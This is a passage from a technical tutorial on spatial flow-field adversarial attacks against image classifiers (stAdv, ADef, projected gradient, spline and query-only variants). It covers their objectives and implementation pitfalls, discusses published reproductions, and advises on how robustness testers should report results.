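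When $\kappa$ is zero, only the penalty is left to reduce once the target label's score matches the highest of the others. The optimiser then weakens the flow until the target's score is barely the highest, so the best flow lies almost exactly on the border between two labels. Rounding the pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255 when saving the image can be enough to undo the attack. A small positive $\kappa$ prevents this but requires a slightly stronger warp.

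### One run

1. Choose the target label, $\kappa$ and $\tau$, and fill the flow field with small random numbers centred on zero.
2. Warp the original image with the current flow.
3. Run the classifier on the warp and compute both terms of the loss from the logits and the flow.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in the flow field. Backpropagation runs from the logits to the warped pixel values, as in a pixel-value attack, and then through the bilinear formula to the reading positions. The penalty adds its own gradient directly.
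5. Pass the loss and gradient to the optimiser, L-BFGS, which proposes a direction. A backtracking line search tries a full step in that direction and shortens it until the loss falls far enough. Every trial step needs a new warp and a new pass through the classifier.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling. The label may change well before that, but the remaining iterations make the flow smoother.
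7. Warp the original once more with the final flow, save the result, reload it and check the label.

L-BFGS uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the loss curves, which usually gives better directions than the latest gradient alone. A full table of the curvature for a 299-by-299 image would have $178{,}802^2$ entries, or about 32 billion, so L-BFGS stores only the last few steps instead.

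The paper does not specify several choices, including the starting flow. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found no public implementation of stAdv, so they wrote one for *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*. They released it as stadv, a package for the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The user inserts a warping layer between the input and the network, adds the two losses after the logits, and passes their sum to SciPy's L-BFGS routine.

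stadv stores 20 past steps and by default stops only when the relative decrease in the loss is about $2\times10^{-15}$. The losses come from 32-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to only about seven digits, so in practice the routine stops when the loss has stopped changing altogether.

In the package's demonstration, Dumont (2018) attacks one MNIST image, a 0, with the randomly chosen target 2 and $\tau=0.05$. The attack succeeds after 8 iterations and 73 evaluations of the loss, with a final loss of 3.042. Since the classifier now labels the image a 2, the misclassification loss is zero and the whole 3.042 is the penalty multiplied by $\tau$. The penalty itself is therefore $3.042/0.05$, or about 61. It has 3,136 terms for an image of this size, so neighbouring flow vectors differ by only about 0.02 pixel on average.

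Later attacks have kept the objective and changed other parts of the method. *SSTA* confines the warp to a selected region of the image and optimises the flow with AdamW, which takes a step from each gradient without a line search. *ARMOR*, from 2026, uses a smoothness weight of 0.1 and then clips the pixel changes to 8/255. Even a tiny shift of a sharp edge exceeds that limit, so the clipped image is often no longer a true warp of the original.

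### What the weight tau does

The penalty adds up lengths without squaring them, so it works like a threshold. If one pixel moves by a distance $d$ while its four neighbours stay still, the penalty rises by $8d$, since the sum counts each pair twice. The pixel therefore moves only if doing so closes the logit gap by more than $8\tau d$, because otherwise the total loss would not fall. At $\tau=0.05$, with the flow in pixels, this threshold is 0.4 logit per pixel of displacement.

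The penalty favours flows in which whole patches move together. When a 10-by-10 block moves as one, only the 40 pairs of neighbouring pixels across its border move differently, so the threshold drops to 0.04 logit per pixel.

The same property means that, along a row, a rise of 1 pixel in the flow adds the same amount to the penalty whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With a penalty on squared differences, the jump would add ten times as much as the ten steps combined. An stAdv flow can therefore have sharp boundaries between patches, which is another reason to run the folding test on it.

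When $\tau$ is large enough, any local movement adds more to the penalty term than it removes from the adversarial loss. The flow then becomes constant and can only shift the whole image, which incurs no penalty. The total loss still falls steeply as the random starting flow smooths out, so a plot of it can make the attack appear to be working. Plotting the two terms separately shows that the penalty approaches zero while the logit gap hardly changes.

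Xiao and colleagues used $\tau=0.05$ for their main experiments. In an appendix, they searched between 0.0005 and 0.05 for a value that let the attack succeed with as little deformation as possible. A tester can do the same by trying about five values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.05, 0.016, 0.005, 0.0016 and 0.0005, and keeping the largest that changes the label. Because this gives the attacker five attempts per image, the resulting success rate isn't comparable with one from a single fixed $\tau$.

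A value of $\tau$ also doesn't carry over from one set-up to another. Doubling all of a network's logits leaves every label the same but halves the effective weight of the penalty. The unit of the flow matters even more. Code that works in grid units penalises the same warp 14 times less than code that works in pixels on a 28-pixel image, and about 150 times less on a 299-pixel one. The stadv package works in pixels. If Xiao and colleagues worked in grid units, as their flow sizes suggest, the package's penalty at $\tau=0.05$ is about 14 times heavier than theirs on MNIST.

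### Success on undefended classifiers

All the results below are white-box, on classifiers trained without any defence and with no displacement limit.

| Test | Classifier | Accuracy on untouched images | $\tau$ | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | MNIST, model A | 98.58% | 0.05 | 99.95% |
| | MNIST, model B | 98.94% | 0.05 | 99.98% |
| | MNIST, model C | 99.11% | 0.05 | 100.00% |
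| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 93.16% | 0.05 | 99.56% |
| | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 95.82% | 0.05 | 98.84% |
| Dumont and colleagues | MNIST, seven-layer network | 99.32% | 0.10 | 92.6% |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | 91.1% | 0.10 | 83.4% |

The attack did almost equally well on the wide ResNet-34, which has 46 million parameters, and the ResNet-32, which has fewer than half a million, so a larger model gave little protection.

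Near-perfect success rates are less impressive when nothing limits the flow. An MNIST image contains both black and white pixels, and an unlimited flow can give each output pixel whichever it needs, so it could turn a 0 into a perfect 7. Success near 100% is therefore possible in principle against any classifier, and the achievement is reaching it with flows that people barely notice. Xiao and colleagues print many such images and also tested people's judgement, but they don't give the sizes of the flows behind these rates. The sizes in their appendix come from the separate runs with a searched $\tau$.

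Dividing the paper's root-mean-square difference between neighbours by its root-mean-square flow gives a measure of smoothness that doesn't depend on the unit. The result is 0.16 for MNIST, 0.80 for CIFAR-10 and 1.35 for the ImageNet-style photographs. A constant flow would score 0, and independent random vectors with four neighbours each would score about 2.8. Relative to their length, the flows on photographs were therefore the least smooth of the three. That fits small movements concentrated around edges, whereas the MNIST flows moved larger areas together. These ratios use averages over images, so they are a poor guide to any single flow.

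Dumont and colleagues' results better show how often the attack reaches a given target, because they tried all nine wrong labels as targets for each image and left out images that the classifier already got wrong. Xiao and colleagues show targeted examples but don't say which images or targets their success rates cover. Dumont and colleagues' lower rates don't contradict the original ones, because they used different networks and twice the nominal $\tau$, possibly in a different unit. Success rates of 92.6% and 83.4% under those conditions are good independent evidence that the attack works.

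They tested rotation-equivariant networks, whose internal features rotate along with the input, hoping that this property, applied patch by patch, would also help against local bending. On MNIST the attack's success rate fell from 92.6% to 80.1% for one such design and 77.7% for another. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 83.4% to 83.1%, even though the same design cut the average success of random-looking whole-image motions (rotations up to 10 degrees combined with shifts up to 3 pixels) from 88.4% to 70.1%. Robustness to rotation evidently gave little robustness to free flows.

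### Where the flow goes

On an MNIST 0 that stAdv caused to be misclassified as a 2, the longest flow vectors follow the edge of the pen stroke. Neighbouring vectors mostly point the same way, but the direction changes along the edge. On a CIFAR-10 aeroplane misclassified as a bird, the movement is again on the object and is larger near its edges. Xiao and colleagues conclude that object boundaries matter for misleading classifiers.

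However, part of this pattern would appear with any classifier, since warps have no effect in areas of uniform colour. The direction of the vectors is more informative because it depends on the target label.

Xiao and colleagues also looked at the network with class activation mapping, which shows where in an image the evidence for a label lies. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small feature maps. For label $c$, the activation map at position $(i,j)$ is

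$$m_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_{k,c}\,a_k(i,j),$$

where $a_k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $w_{k,c}$ is the weight that connects it to the label's logit. High values mark regions that raise the logit.

The map highlights the bike in the original mountain-bike photograph, and different regions in the goldfish, dog and cat versions. Some difference is unavoidable if each map shows the predicted label, because the weights $w_{k,c}$ change with the label. The maps confirm that some part of the image supports each target label, but they don't isolate what the warp did to the features. A better comparison would show the map for one fixed label before and after the attack.

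In a second example, Inception-v3 labels a photograph "cinema" based on both a tower and a building. Xiao and colleagues attacked the photograph with two pixel-value attacks and stAdv, using "missile" as the target. For all three attacks, the maps covered only the tower, which is shaped like a missile. When they showed the same images to an adversarially trained version of the network, only the stAdv image was still labelled "missile", though one photograph isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

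A defender also shouldn't treat a normal-looking explanation map as a sign that the image is safe. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents attacks that target the label and the explanation map together, so that a misclassified image gets a map much like the original's. The main version changes pixel values. Another uses stAdv's objective and optimises the flow with Adam, which is closely related to AdamW.

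### Faults that stop the attack

A faulty attack makes a weak classifier look robust, and stAdv offers several ways to go wrong without an error message.

The worst comes from the square root in the penalty. If two neighbouring flow vectors differ by $(a,b)$, the penalty includes $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, whose derivative with respect to $a$ is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

At zero flow this is $0/0$, which a computer records as NaN, "not a number". L-BFGS combines all the gradient entries to compute its search direction, so a single NaN spoils the entire flow field. The warped image and the logits then become all NaN too. A careless test can count this as success. NumPy's argmax function normally returns the position of the largest entry in a list, but it returns the first position when every entry is NaN. Each ruined MNIST image therefore gets the label 0, and about 90% of the test images aren't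 zeros. In other code the optimiser stops at once and returns the unwarped image, so the success rate equals the classifier's ordinary error rate.

stadv prevents the fault by adding $10^{-8}$ under the square root. A random start alone isn't a complete cure, since the penalty drives many of the differences towards zero later in the run. The added constant blurs the penalty for differences below about 0.0001. That is negligible in pixels, but in grid units on a 299-pixel image it corresponds to 0.015 pixel, so code that works in grid units may need a smaller constant.

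Flat regions cause a milder problem. Most of an MNIST image is blank, and the misclassification loss has zero gradient at any blank pixel surrounded by blank pixels, even if a pen stroke is only two pixels away. Such a pixel moves only because the penalty pulls it along with neighbours nearer the stroke, so setting $\tau$ to zero can make the search worse as well as making the flow rougher. The gradient map is normally zero over most of a digit image, but a map that is zero everywhere suggests that the code has rounded the reading positions to whole pixels or converted the image to integers.

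The kinks in bilinear interpolation matter most at zero flow. Dumont's code handles them by always taking the difference with the pixel to the right or below, so it misses useful moves to the left or up. In the row [0, 0, 1, 1], pixel 3 gets a slope of zero even though moving left would lower its value. It is therefore still worthwhile to start from a small random flow.

Kinks in the loss also make it harder for L-BFGS to minimise, because the method assumes a smooth loss. They occur in the interpolation, the penalty, the network and wherever the inner maximum switches to another label. The demonstration needed 73 loss evaluations for 8 iterations, or about nine per iteration, while a smooth problem usually needs one or two. Among the few entries of the final gradient that the notebook prints, some are as large as 0.026, whereas at a smooth minimum they would be close to zero. The run most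 likely ended at the kink where the target label's score equals the highest score among the other labels. That is a good place to end, but a line search that stalls early can also produce a high evaluation count and a nonzero gradient.

The demonstration's starting flow is a poor one to copy. Dumont fills it with random numbers between 0 and 1, in pixels, so the average vector is half a pixel to the right and half a pixel down. The image therefore starts the run shifted and blurred, with a penalty of roughly 1,700. The demonstration penalises any flow at the border of the image, which helps to remove the shift. With the package's default border setting, a constant shift adds no penalty, and part of it could remain in the result. A tester might then mistake the effect of interpolation blur for the effect of the attack.

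The package also uses an unusual definition of "neighbour": its penalty compares each pixel only with the four that touch it diagonally. If the pixels are coloured like a chessboard, diagonal neighbours always share a colour, so the two colours can move almost independently. For the checkerboard flow of ±0.3 pixel on a 28-by-28 image, the penalty is 1,814 with horizontal and vertical neighbours but about 130 in the package, all of it from the border. The package's penalty therefore barely restrains one of the roughest flows possible. Xiao and colleagues write of adjacent pixels, which normally include those beside, above and below, so a tester should add these pairs to the code.

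Attacking many images at once also causes trouble, because the package adds up their losses and treats all their flows as one long list. A single line search then sets the step length for the entire batch. An image that needs a short step can force the others to take one too, and the result for each image can depend on which others are in its batch. Running L-BFGS on one image at a time avoids this. Adam is easier to use on batches because it has no line search.

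### A failed reproduction

In *Reproduction of Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, four students (den Haan, He and colleagues) rebuilt the MNIST experiment in PyTorch, working only from the original paper. Their versions of models A, B and C were about as accurate as the originals, but the attack mostly failed. Model A gave any wrong label to only 17.85% of the attacked images, compared with 99.95% in the original paper, and models B and C were even harder to fool. The students mention another public attempt that reached 38.0%.

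Reproducing the attack required some guesses, because the paper doesn't give the starting flow or the main L-BFGS settings, such as the number of steps. It also doesn't say how Xiao and colleagues chose the test images and targets, or whether the success rates count only the target label or any wrong label. Nor does it say how they trained the MNIST networks, though the matching accuracies suggest that this omission did little harm.

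The gap must come mainly from a fault in the search for the flow. Den Haan and colleagues suggest that their test set may explain part of it, since they attacked each of the 10,000 test images with one random target instead of all nine. That can't be the reason, because a random sample of 10,000 attacks estimates the average over all 90,000 to within about one percentage point.

Several known faults could explain their result, though none has been identified as the actual cause. They tried starting flows of zeros, random numbers and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Zeros trigger the square-root fault unless the code guards against it, and noise that large, if it was measured in pixels, gives an even rougher start than the one in the stadv demonstration. PyTorch's L-BFGS routine performs no line search unless the user asks for one, and the only optimiser settings they report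 varying are the number of steps, the number of iterations and the learning rate. They also tuned the starting flow only on model A, which they think explains the lower rates on the other two models.

The exercise is weak evidence against stAdv, because it is course work with no outside review and doesn't compare its code with the stadv package. Dumont and colleagues had reached 92.6% on MNIST with that package, under a nominally heavier penalty. The exercise is stronger evidence that a competent reader can follow the paper's printed formulas and still end up with an attack that hardly works. A tester should therefore run the same code on an undefended classifier before using stAdv on a defended one. If it succeeds on far fewer than 90% of MNIST images on the undefended classifier, the attack needs repair, and a low success rate on the defended classifier can't be used to judge the defence.

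## Attacks with a fixed displacement limit

Suppose an attack can fool classifier A on every test image with displacements of 0.2 pixel, but needs 1.5 pixels to fool classifier B on any of them. stAdv's objective doesn't cap the displacement, so it could succeed on every image for both and make them look equally weak. Using the same penalty weight for both doesn't help, because the weight's effect depends on the scale of the network's logits. With a limit of 0.5 pixel, the attack can fool A on every image but B on none.

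An attack can apply a displacement limit after its search or during it. ADef searches for a small flow that changes the label, then checks whether the flow is within the limit. Zhang and Wang's projected gradient attack keeps the flow within the limit throughout the search and tries to maximize the classifier's loss.

### The ADef step

Each step of ADef estimates the smallest flow that would make the classifier score a target label as high as the true one. Alaifari and colleagues adapted this step from DeepFool, an attack that changes pixel values.

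Let $F$ be the target label's logit minus the true label's logit. It is negative for a correctly classified image, so write the gap as $m=-F(x)$. For a small flow $f$, the score changes by about $\sum_p d_p\cdot f_p$, where

$$d_p=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_p}\,\nabla x_p$$

is the derivative from the chain rule given earlier: the classifier's reaction to the pixel's value times the image gradient. To close the gap, the flow has to satisfy

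$$\sum_p d_p\cdot f_p=m .$$

This is one equation with two unknowns per pixel, so infinitely many flows solve it. ADef takes the least-squares solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements:

$$f_p=\frac{m}{\sum_q\|d_q\|^2}\;d_p .$$

Any other solution equals this one plus a part that adds length without changing the score.

Take a row of four pixels with values [0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8] and allow only horizontal movement. The true label has a logit of 9 and the target a logit of 7, so $m=2$. The differences between each pixel and its right-hand neighbour are 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0. Suppose the score $F$ would change by 5, 5, −4 and 3 for each unit of brightness added to the four pixels. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives $d=(1,3,0,0)$, in logits per pixel of displacement. Changing the brightness of the last two pixels would change $F$, but they lie in a flat area, so moving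 them has no effect.

The squared entries of $d$ add up to 10, so the flow is $\tfrac{2}{10}d=(0.2,\,0.6,\,0,\,0)$. The warped row is [0.04, 0.56, 0.8, 0.8], and the predicted change in the score is $1\times0.2+3\times0.6=2$, which equals the gap.

A real network isn't linear, so the gap might shrink only to 0.3. ADef then recomputes the derivatives on the warped image and takes another step, repeating until the label changes. If several target labels are allowed, it computes a flow for each at every step and applies the flow whose largest displacement is smallest.

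Because each step aims to give two labels equal scores, the search can end on the border between them. In that case, Alaifari and colleagues multiply the total flow by an overshoot factor, 1.2 on MNIST and 1.1 on ImageNet. A factor of 1.1 would lengthen the 0.6-pixel vector in the example to 0.66 pixels.

Least squares minimises the sum of squared displacements, but the limit applies to the largest displacement. In the example, moving both useful pixels by 0.5 would also close the gap, since $1\times0.5+3\times0.5=2$. ADef's flow would exceed a limit of 0.55 pixel, although this alternative flow would stay within it. ADef can therefore underestimate how many images are vulnerable at a given limit.

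### Why the smoothed flow still closes the gap

The least-squares flow can change abruptly from one pixel to the next. ADef smooths it with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors around it. Smoothing alone would generally leave the flow too weak or too strong to close the gap between the two class scores exactly, so ADef also rescales the flow.

Write $S$ for the filter and $\alpha=Sd$ for the smoothed derivatives. ADef uses

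$$\tilde f=\frac{m}{\sum_q\|\alpha_q\|^2}\;S\alpha .$$

The filter is symmetric, meaning that pixel $q$ contributes to the average at $p$ with the same weight as $p$ contributes to the average at $q$. It can therefore move from one side of the product to the other:

$$\sum_p d_p\cdot(S\alpha)_p=\sum_p (Sd)_p\cdot\alpha_p=\sum_p\|\alpha_p\|^2 .$$

Multiplying by the scale factor gives exactly $m$, so the smoothed flow solves the same equation. The filter appears twice because ADef in effect considers only flows that are blurred versions of another field $v$. The least-squares choice of $v$ is proportional to $Sd$, and blurring it again gives the flow.

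With filter weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and zeros beyond the ends of the row, the flow in the example becomes about (0.41, 0.53, 0.31, 0.07). The score still changes by $0.41+3\times0.53=2$. The last two pixels now move with their neighbours, although their movement doesn't affect the score, and the sum of squared displacements rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

Smoothing increases the largest displacement more when neighbouring pixels need to move in opposite directions. With $d=(0,3,-3,0)$ and the same gap, the unsmoothed flow is (0, 0.33, −0.33, 0) and the smoothed one is (0.5, 0.33, −0.33, −0.5). The largest displacement rises by half and now occurs at the two outer pixels, which don't affect the score.

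Alaifari and colleagues measured how much the filter weakens the attack on Inception-v3 by varying the filter's standard deviation, with the same 3-pixel limit as before.

| Standard deviation of the filter (pixels) | Success rate | Mean largest displacement (pixels) | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 4.0 |
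| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 5.5 |

Smoothing with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the success rate by only 0.18 percentage points and shortens the attack by about one iteration. At a standard deviation of 8, about a third of the attacks fail, though the classifier doesn't always keep the right label in these cases. For a photograph of a recreational vehicle, ADef found a smooth flow that changed the label, but its largest displacement exceeded the 3-pixel limit. Alaifari and colleagues suggest that this limit may be too strict for smooth flows on large images.

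### ADef's success rates

These are the white-box results behind the displacements given earlier, all for normally trained classifiers.

| Classifier | 3-pixel limit as share of width | Success rate | Robust accuracy | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 10.7% | 99.85% | 0.1% | 7.0 |
| MNIST-B | 10.7% | 99.51% | 0.5% | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.0% | 98.94% | 0.8% | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.3% | 99.78% | 0.2% | 4.2 |

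The success rates are nearly equal, but the test was easier on MNIST than on ImageNet. A three-pixel displacement is small in a photograph but can reshape a pen stroke in a 28-pixel-wide MNIST image. Alaifari and colleagues point out an MNIST example of a 4 whose top has curved so much that the digit looks more like a 9. ADef also had nine possible target labels on MNIST but only one on ImageNet.

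The target can determine whether an attack stays within a displacement limit. For one handwritten 9, the largest displacement was 0.57 pixel when the target was 4 and 2.53 pixels when it was 1. Attacks on this image would count as successes for all nine targets under a 3-pixel limit, but only for the target 4 under a 1-pixel limit.

One ADef run also gives the success rate at any lower limit, because it produces a displacement for every image it fools. A tester can count the displacements within that limit without repeating the attack. Alaifari and colleagues plot the distributions of these displacements, and most are well below 3 pixels for normally trained classifiers. The rates at low limits are lower bounds, since ADef doesn't find the smallest possible flow.

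### Projected gradient on the flow

Zhang and Wang adapted PGD, the standard pixel-value attack, to flow fields. Their attack looks for the flow that maximises the classification loss $L$ while no vector is longer than a limit $\varepsilon$. It starts from a random flow within the limit and repeats

$$f^{t+1}=\Pi\left(f^{t}+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_f L}{\|\nabla_f L\|}\right),$$

where the division applies to each pixel's vector separately, $\alpha$ is the step size in pixels, and $\Pi$ shortens any vector that is longer than $\varepsilon$ to exactly that length.

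Suppose a pixel's current flow is (0.2, 0.1) and its gradient is (0.004, 0.003). Dividing the gradient by its length, 0.005, gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). A step of 0.15 pixel in that direction takes the flow to (0.32, 0.19), which is 0.37 pixel long. With a limit of 0.3 pixel, the projection shortens it to about (0.26, 0.15).

Gradients can differ greatly between a sharp edge and a faint texture. Without the normalisation, a few edge pixels would reach the limit while most of the image hardly moved. Ordinary PGD avoids this by taking the sign of each gradient component, but on a flow that would force every vector towards a diagonal. Zhang and Wang's version gives all the vectors the same length without changing their directions. This is also the best choice to first order under this kind of limit, because each pixel contributes most to the loss when it moves the full distance along its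 own gradient. In the earlier ADef example, this is the solution that moves both useful pixels by 0.5.

The formula gives $0/0$ at pixels whose gradient is exactly zero, such as those in the blank background of a digit. This produces the same NaN fault as stAdv's square root. Code can avoid it by leaving such pixels unchanged or adding a tiny constant to the denominator.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang took 20 steps of 0.15 pixel with their limit of 0.3 pixel. This white-box attack reduced the accuracy of a normally trained wide ResNet from 95.6% to 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 0.0%. Their limit and ADef's limit on Inception-v3 are both about 1% of the image's width, which has been enough to defeat undefended classifiers on both small and large images.

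The loss usually keeps rising after the predicted label changes, so the attack tends to use the full displacement allowed even when a tenth of it would have changed the label. The average displacement of its flows is therefore close to the limit for any classifier and doesn't measure robustness. To compare classifiers, a tester should run the attack at several limits and plot accuracy against the limit.

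Papers should also report the number of attack steps with the result. Zhang and Wang found that more steps made the attack stronger against an Lp-trained classifier. If doubling the steps or adding more random starts still lowers accuracy noticeably, the search hasn't converged and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

### Why the original is warped once

Each step updates the total flow, and the program then applies that total to the original image. Warping the latest image again instead would damage the test in two ways.

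One problem with warping an image repeatedly is the build-up of blur described earlier. After 20 shifts of 0.15 pixel, an alternating pattern keeps less than a thousandth of its contrast, even if half the shifts go left and half go right, so that the picture ends up where it started. A classifier that fails on the repeatedly warped image may be failing because of the blur rather than the displacement.

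Repeated warping also makes the limit hard to enforce. If the program checks only the flow of the current step, it sees 0.15 pixel each time, while the picture may have moved by 3 pixels over 20 steps. Adding the flows up afterwards doesn't give the exact displacement either. If an image is warped by $f_1$ and the result by $f_2$, the output pixel $p$ takes its value from

$$p+f_2(p)+f_1\big(p+f_2(p)\big),$$

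so the first flow has to be read at the shifted position, not at $p$. If $f_1$ changes by 0.2 pixel from one pixel to the next and $f_2$ is 0.3 pixel long, the simple sum is wrong by about 0.06 pixel.

The error is usually tolerable over ADef's four to seven steps. But applying the summed flow to the original image produces a slightly different image from the one on which the search ended, so a tester who does this should check the label again.

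### What the attack loses without a smoothness term

Zhang and Wang's limit of 0.3 pixel still allows the checkerboard flow that made a clean edge ragged. The normalisation makes such roughness more likely because a pixel with a weak, noisy gradient moves as far as one with a strong gradient, whereas ADef would barely move the pixel with the weak gradient.

Some of the attack's success may therefore come from roughened edges rather than bending. The random flow used as a control should be as rough as the attack's flow, or the comparison will underestimate the damage roughness does by itself.

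A tester who wants smoother flows can subtract stAdv's penalty from the loss, or blur the gradient field before normalising it, as ADef does with its derivatives. Both weaken the search at a given limit. The tester then has to report the smoothing strength with the limit, because the limit alone no longer describes the attack.

### The dispute over gradient search

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that gradient methods can't reliably find the worst rotations and shifts. Zhang and Wang report the opposite for flow fields and present their result as a disagreement with Engstrom and colleagues.

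The pattern in the CIFAR-10 results for rotations and shifts, given at the start, also held on MNIST and ImageNet. On MNIST, 200 gradient steps left a normally trained classifier with 79.84% accuracy, while a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift left 26.02%. On ImageNet the figures were 63.12% and 31.42%. Trying ten random combinations also lowered accuracy more than the 200 gradient steps did on both datasets. On MNIST, the main obstacle for the gradient steps was large flat regions in the loss, where the gradient gives no direction, rather than the local peaks mentioned earlier.

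Both findings can be right, because a shift moves all pixels together while a free flow can move each one separately. When the whole image shifts by a vector $v$, the loss changes to first order by $v\cdot\sum_p d_p$, with $d_p$ now the derivative of the loss. The derivatives at different pixels point in different directions and largely cancel in the sum. A free flow avoids this cancellation by letting every pixel move along its own derivative, so with a displacement limit $\varepsilon$ the first-order change can reach $\varepsilon\sum_p\|d_p\|$.

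If the derivatives of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels had equal lengths and random directions, the second sum would be about $\sqrt{1024}=32$ times the first. A free flow of 0.1 pixel would then have roughly the same effect as a shift of 3 pixels. Real derivatives aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but experimental results are consistent with it. A search over a grid of shifts of up to 3 pixels left Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with 66.17% accuracy, whereas Zhang and Wang's free flow of at most 0.3 pixel left theirs with 0.1%. The networks differed, but hardly enough to explain such a gap.

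This matters for gradient search because the gradient comes from the differences between adjacent pixels, so it is a poor guide to the effect of moving a pixel several pixels away. A free flow can usually change the label while the displacements are still small enough for the gradient to be useful, but a rotation or shift often can't.

A free flow also has far more directions in which to escape a local peak. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the peaks are such an obstacle because their attack has so few parameters.

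Zhang and Wang's evidence is strongest for undefended classifiers, where accuracy falls to almost zero and a better search could lower it only slightly. If a defended classifier keeps 40% accuracy under the same attack, the search may have missed flows that would fool it. A free flow limited to 0.3 pixel doesn't include a 3-pixel shift or a 30-degree rotation, so testing those motions also requires the grid.

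### Moving a few control points

An attack can search over more than three numbers but fewer than two per pixel by moving a few points and letting the rest of the image follow. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses nine such points against classifiers that identify vehicles in radar images. The attack, SRAW, divides the image into a 3-by-3 grid, puts a control point at the centre of each cell, and optimises the nine displacements, 18 numbers in all.

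A thin-plate spline turns these into a flow for the whole image. It behaves like a thin metal sheet pinned at the control points, and it passes through them with the least possible bending energy. The horizontal reading position at $(u,v)$ is

$$g(u,v)=a_1+a_u u+a_v v+\sum_{i=1}^{9}w_i\,U\big(\|P_i-(u,v)\|\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\ln r,$$

where $P_i$ is the $i$-th control point. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical position. The first three terms describe a motion of the whole image, such as a shift or a stretch, and the others bend it locally. The program finds the coefficients by solving a small set of linear equations, so gradients can flow back through the spline to the control points.

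SRAW gives the centre point, where the vehicle is, a tighter displacement limit than the eight points around it. Zhang and colleagues chose this because their classifiers relied heavily on the background, where people are also less likely to notice a change. Each step averages the gradients from several warped copies because a single gradient can be noisy when so few numbers control the image, which fits with Engstrom and colleagues' experience. It then adds momentum from earlier steps and projects the displacements back within their limits.

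SRAW needs to choose only 18 numbers for its attack. In white-box tests on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten vehicle types, its success rate averaged 78.62% over eight networks, ranging from 70.59% to 85.94%. The best of eight other attacks averaged 74.11%. Some of those attacks change pixel values under an L-infinity limit, so the comparison isn't between attacks of equal strength.

Some pixels can move farther than the limit set on the control points. If the outer control points move outwards by 2 pixels and the spline stretches the image evenly, the pixels at the border move by 3, because they are 1.5 times as far from the centre. A tester should therefore compute the full flow field and report its largest displacement. SRAW also resamples the image with bicubic interpolation, which can produce values outside the valid range. Zhang and colleagues say that the method works best when object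 and background are easy to separate, and that producing such a warp in a real radar signal remains difficult.

### Searching with queries alone

All of these gradient searches need access to the classifier's internals. *STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a flow-field attack that needs only the scores the classifier returns. It estimates the gradient by trying random flows and checking which ones bring the classifier closer to a mistake.

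STBA keeps a current flow $\mu$ and at each step draws ten random variations of it. It queries the classifier with the ten resulting images and computes a loss for each, made up of a misclassification term and stAdv's smoothness penalty. It then standardises the losses, so that flows better than the average of the ten get negative values $\hat L_k$ and worse ones get positive values. The estimated gradient is

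$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\hat L_k\,\epsilon_k ,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the random change in the $k$-th flow. Stepping against it moves $\mu$ towards the changes that helped and away from those that hurt. Each estimate can only combine ten random directions out of thousands, so it is crude, but a run of 1,000 queries allows about a hundred of them.

The attack also warps only the image's edges and fine texture, where a small displacement has the most effect. It isolates them by blurring the image slightly and subtracting the blurred version, then warps them and adds the blurred version back. In tests on VGG-19 networks with 1,000 queries, this succeeded on 99.1% to 99.6% of images across four datasets, while warping only the blurred version succeeded on 27.7% to 48.1%.

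With the same allowance, STBA fooled sixteen normally trained classifiers on 95.87% to 100% of images. In the VGG-19 tests, it averaged between 133 and 242 queries, depending on the dataset. Lp-trained classifiers took more queries, but STBA still fooled most of them on most images.

These are strong results for query-only access, but they were not measured at a single displacement limit. STBA clips each component of the flow to a range that starts at ±0.1 and widens during the run. It therefore allows larger flows on images that take more queries to fool, and the success rate at 10,000 queries includes flows of many sizes.

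The result is also not a true warp of the original. Blurring the row [0, 0, 1, 1] with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ gives [0, 0.25, 0.75, 1], and subtracting this from the row leaves the fine detail [0, −0.25, 0.25, 0]. If the detail moves by 0.1 pixel and the blurred part stays still, the first pixel becomes −0.025, which no bilinear warp of the row could produce. Liu and colleagues also report jagged distortions in some images, which they attribute to rough gradient estimates.

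### Choosing an attack

Projected gradient is the best attack to start with when comparing classifiers, because every classifier faces the same stated limit. ADef is a useful second attack because it is quick when there are few target labels and can succeed on images where the projected search got stuck. A tester can count a classifier as fooled on an image if either attack finds an adversarial flow within the limit. stAdv is more useful for making individual examples with smooth flows than for ranking classifiers.

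| Attack | When to choose it | What to state with the success rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv (penalised) | Making a smooth adversarial example, often with a chosen target, when no fixed limit is needed | Penalty weight, unit of the flow, optimiser settings, displacements reached | Different classifiers may face attacks of different strength |
| ADef | Estimating how much displacement each image needs, or checking an undefended classifier quickly | Limit, filter width, overshoot, allowed target labels | May miss an allowed flow because it doesn't minimise the largest displacement |
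| Projected gradient | Comparing classifiers at the same limit, or producing many examples for training | Limit in pixels, image size, number and size of steps, random starts, any smoothing | Flows can be rough, and each new limit needs a new run |

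## Checking that the warped image still looks natural

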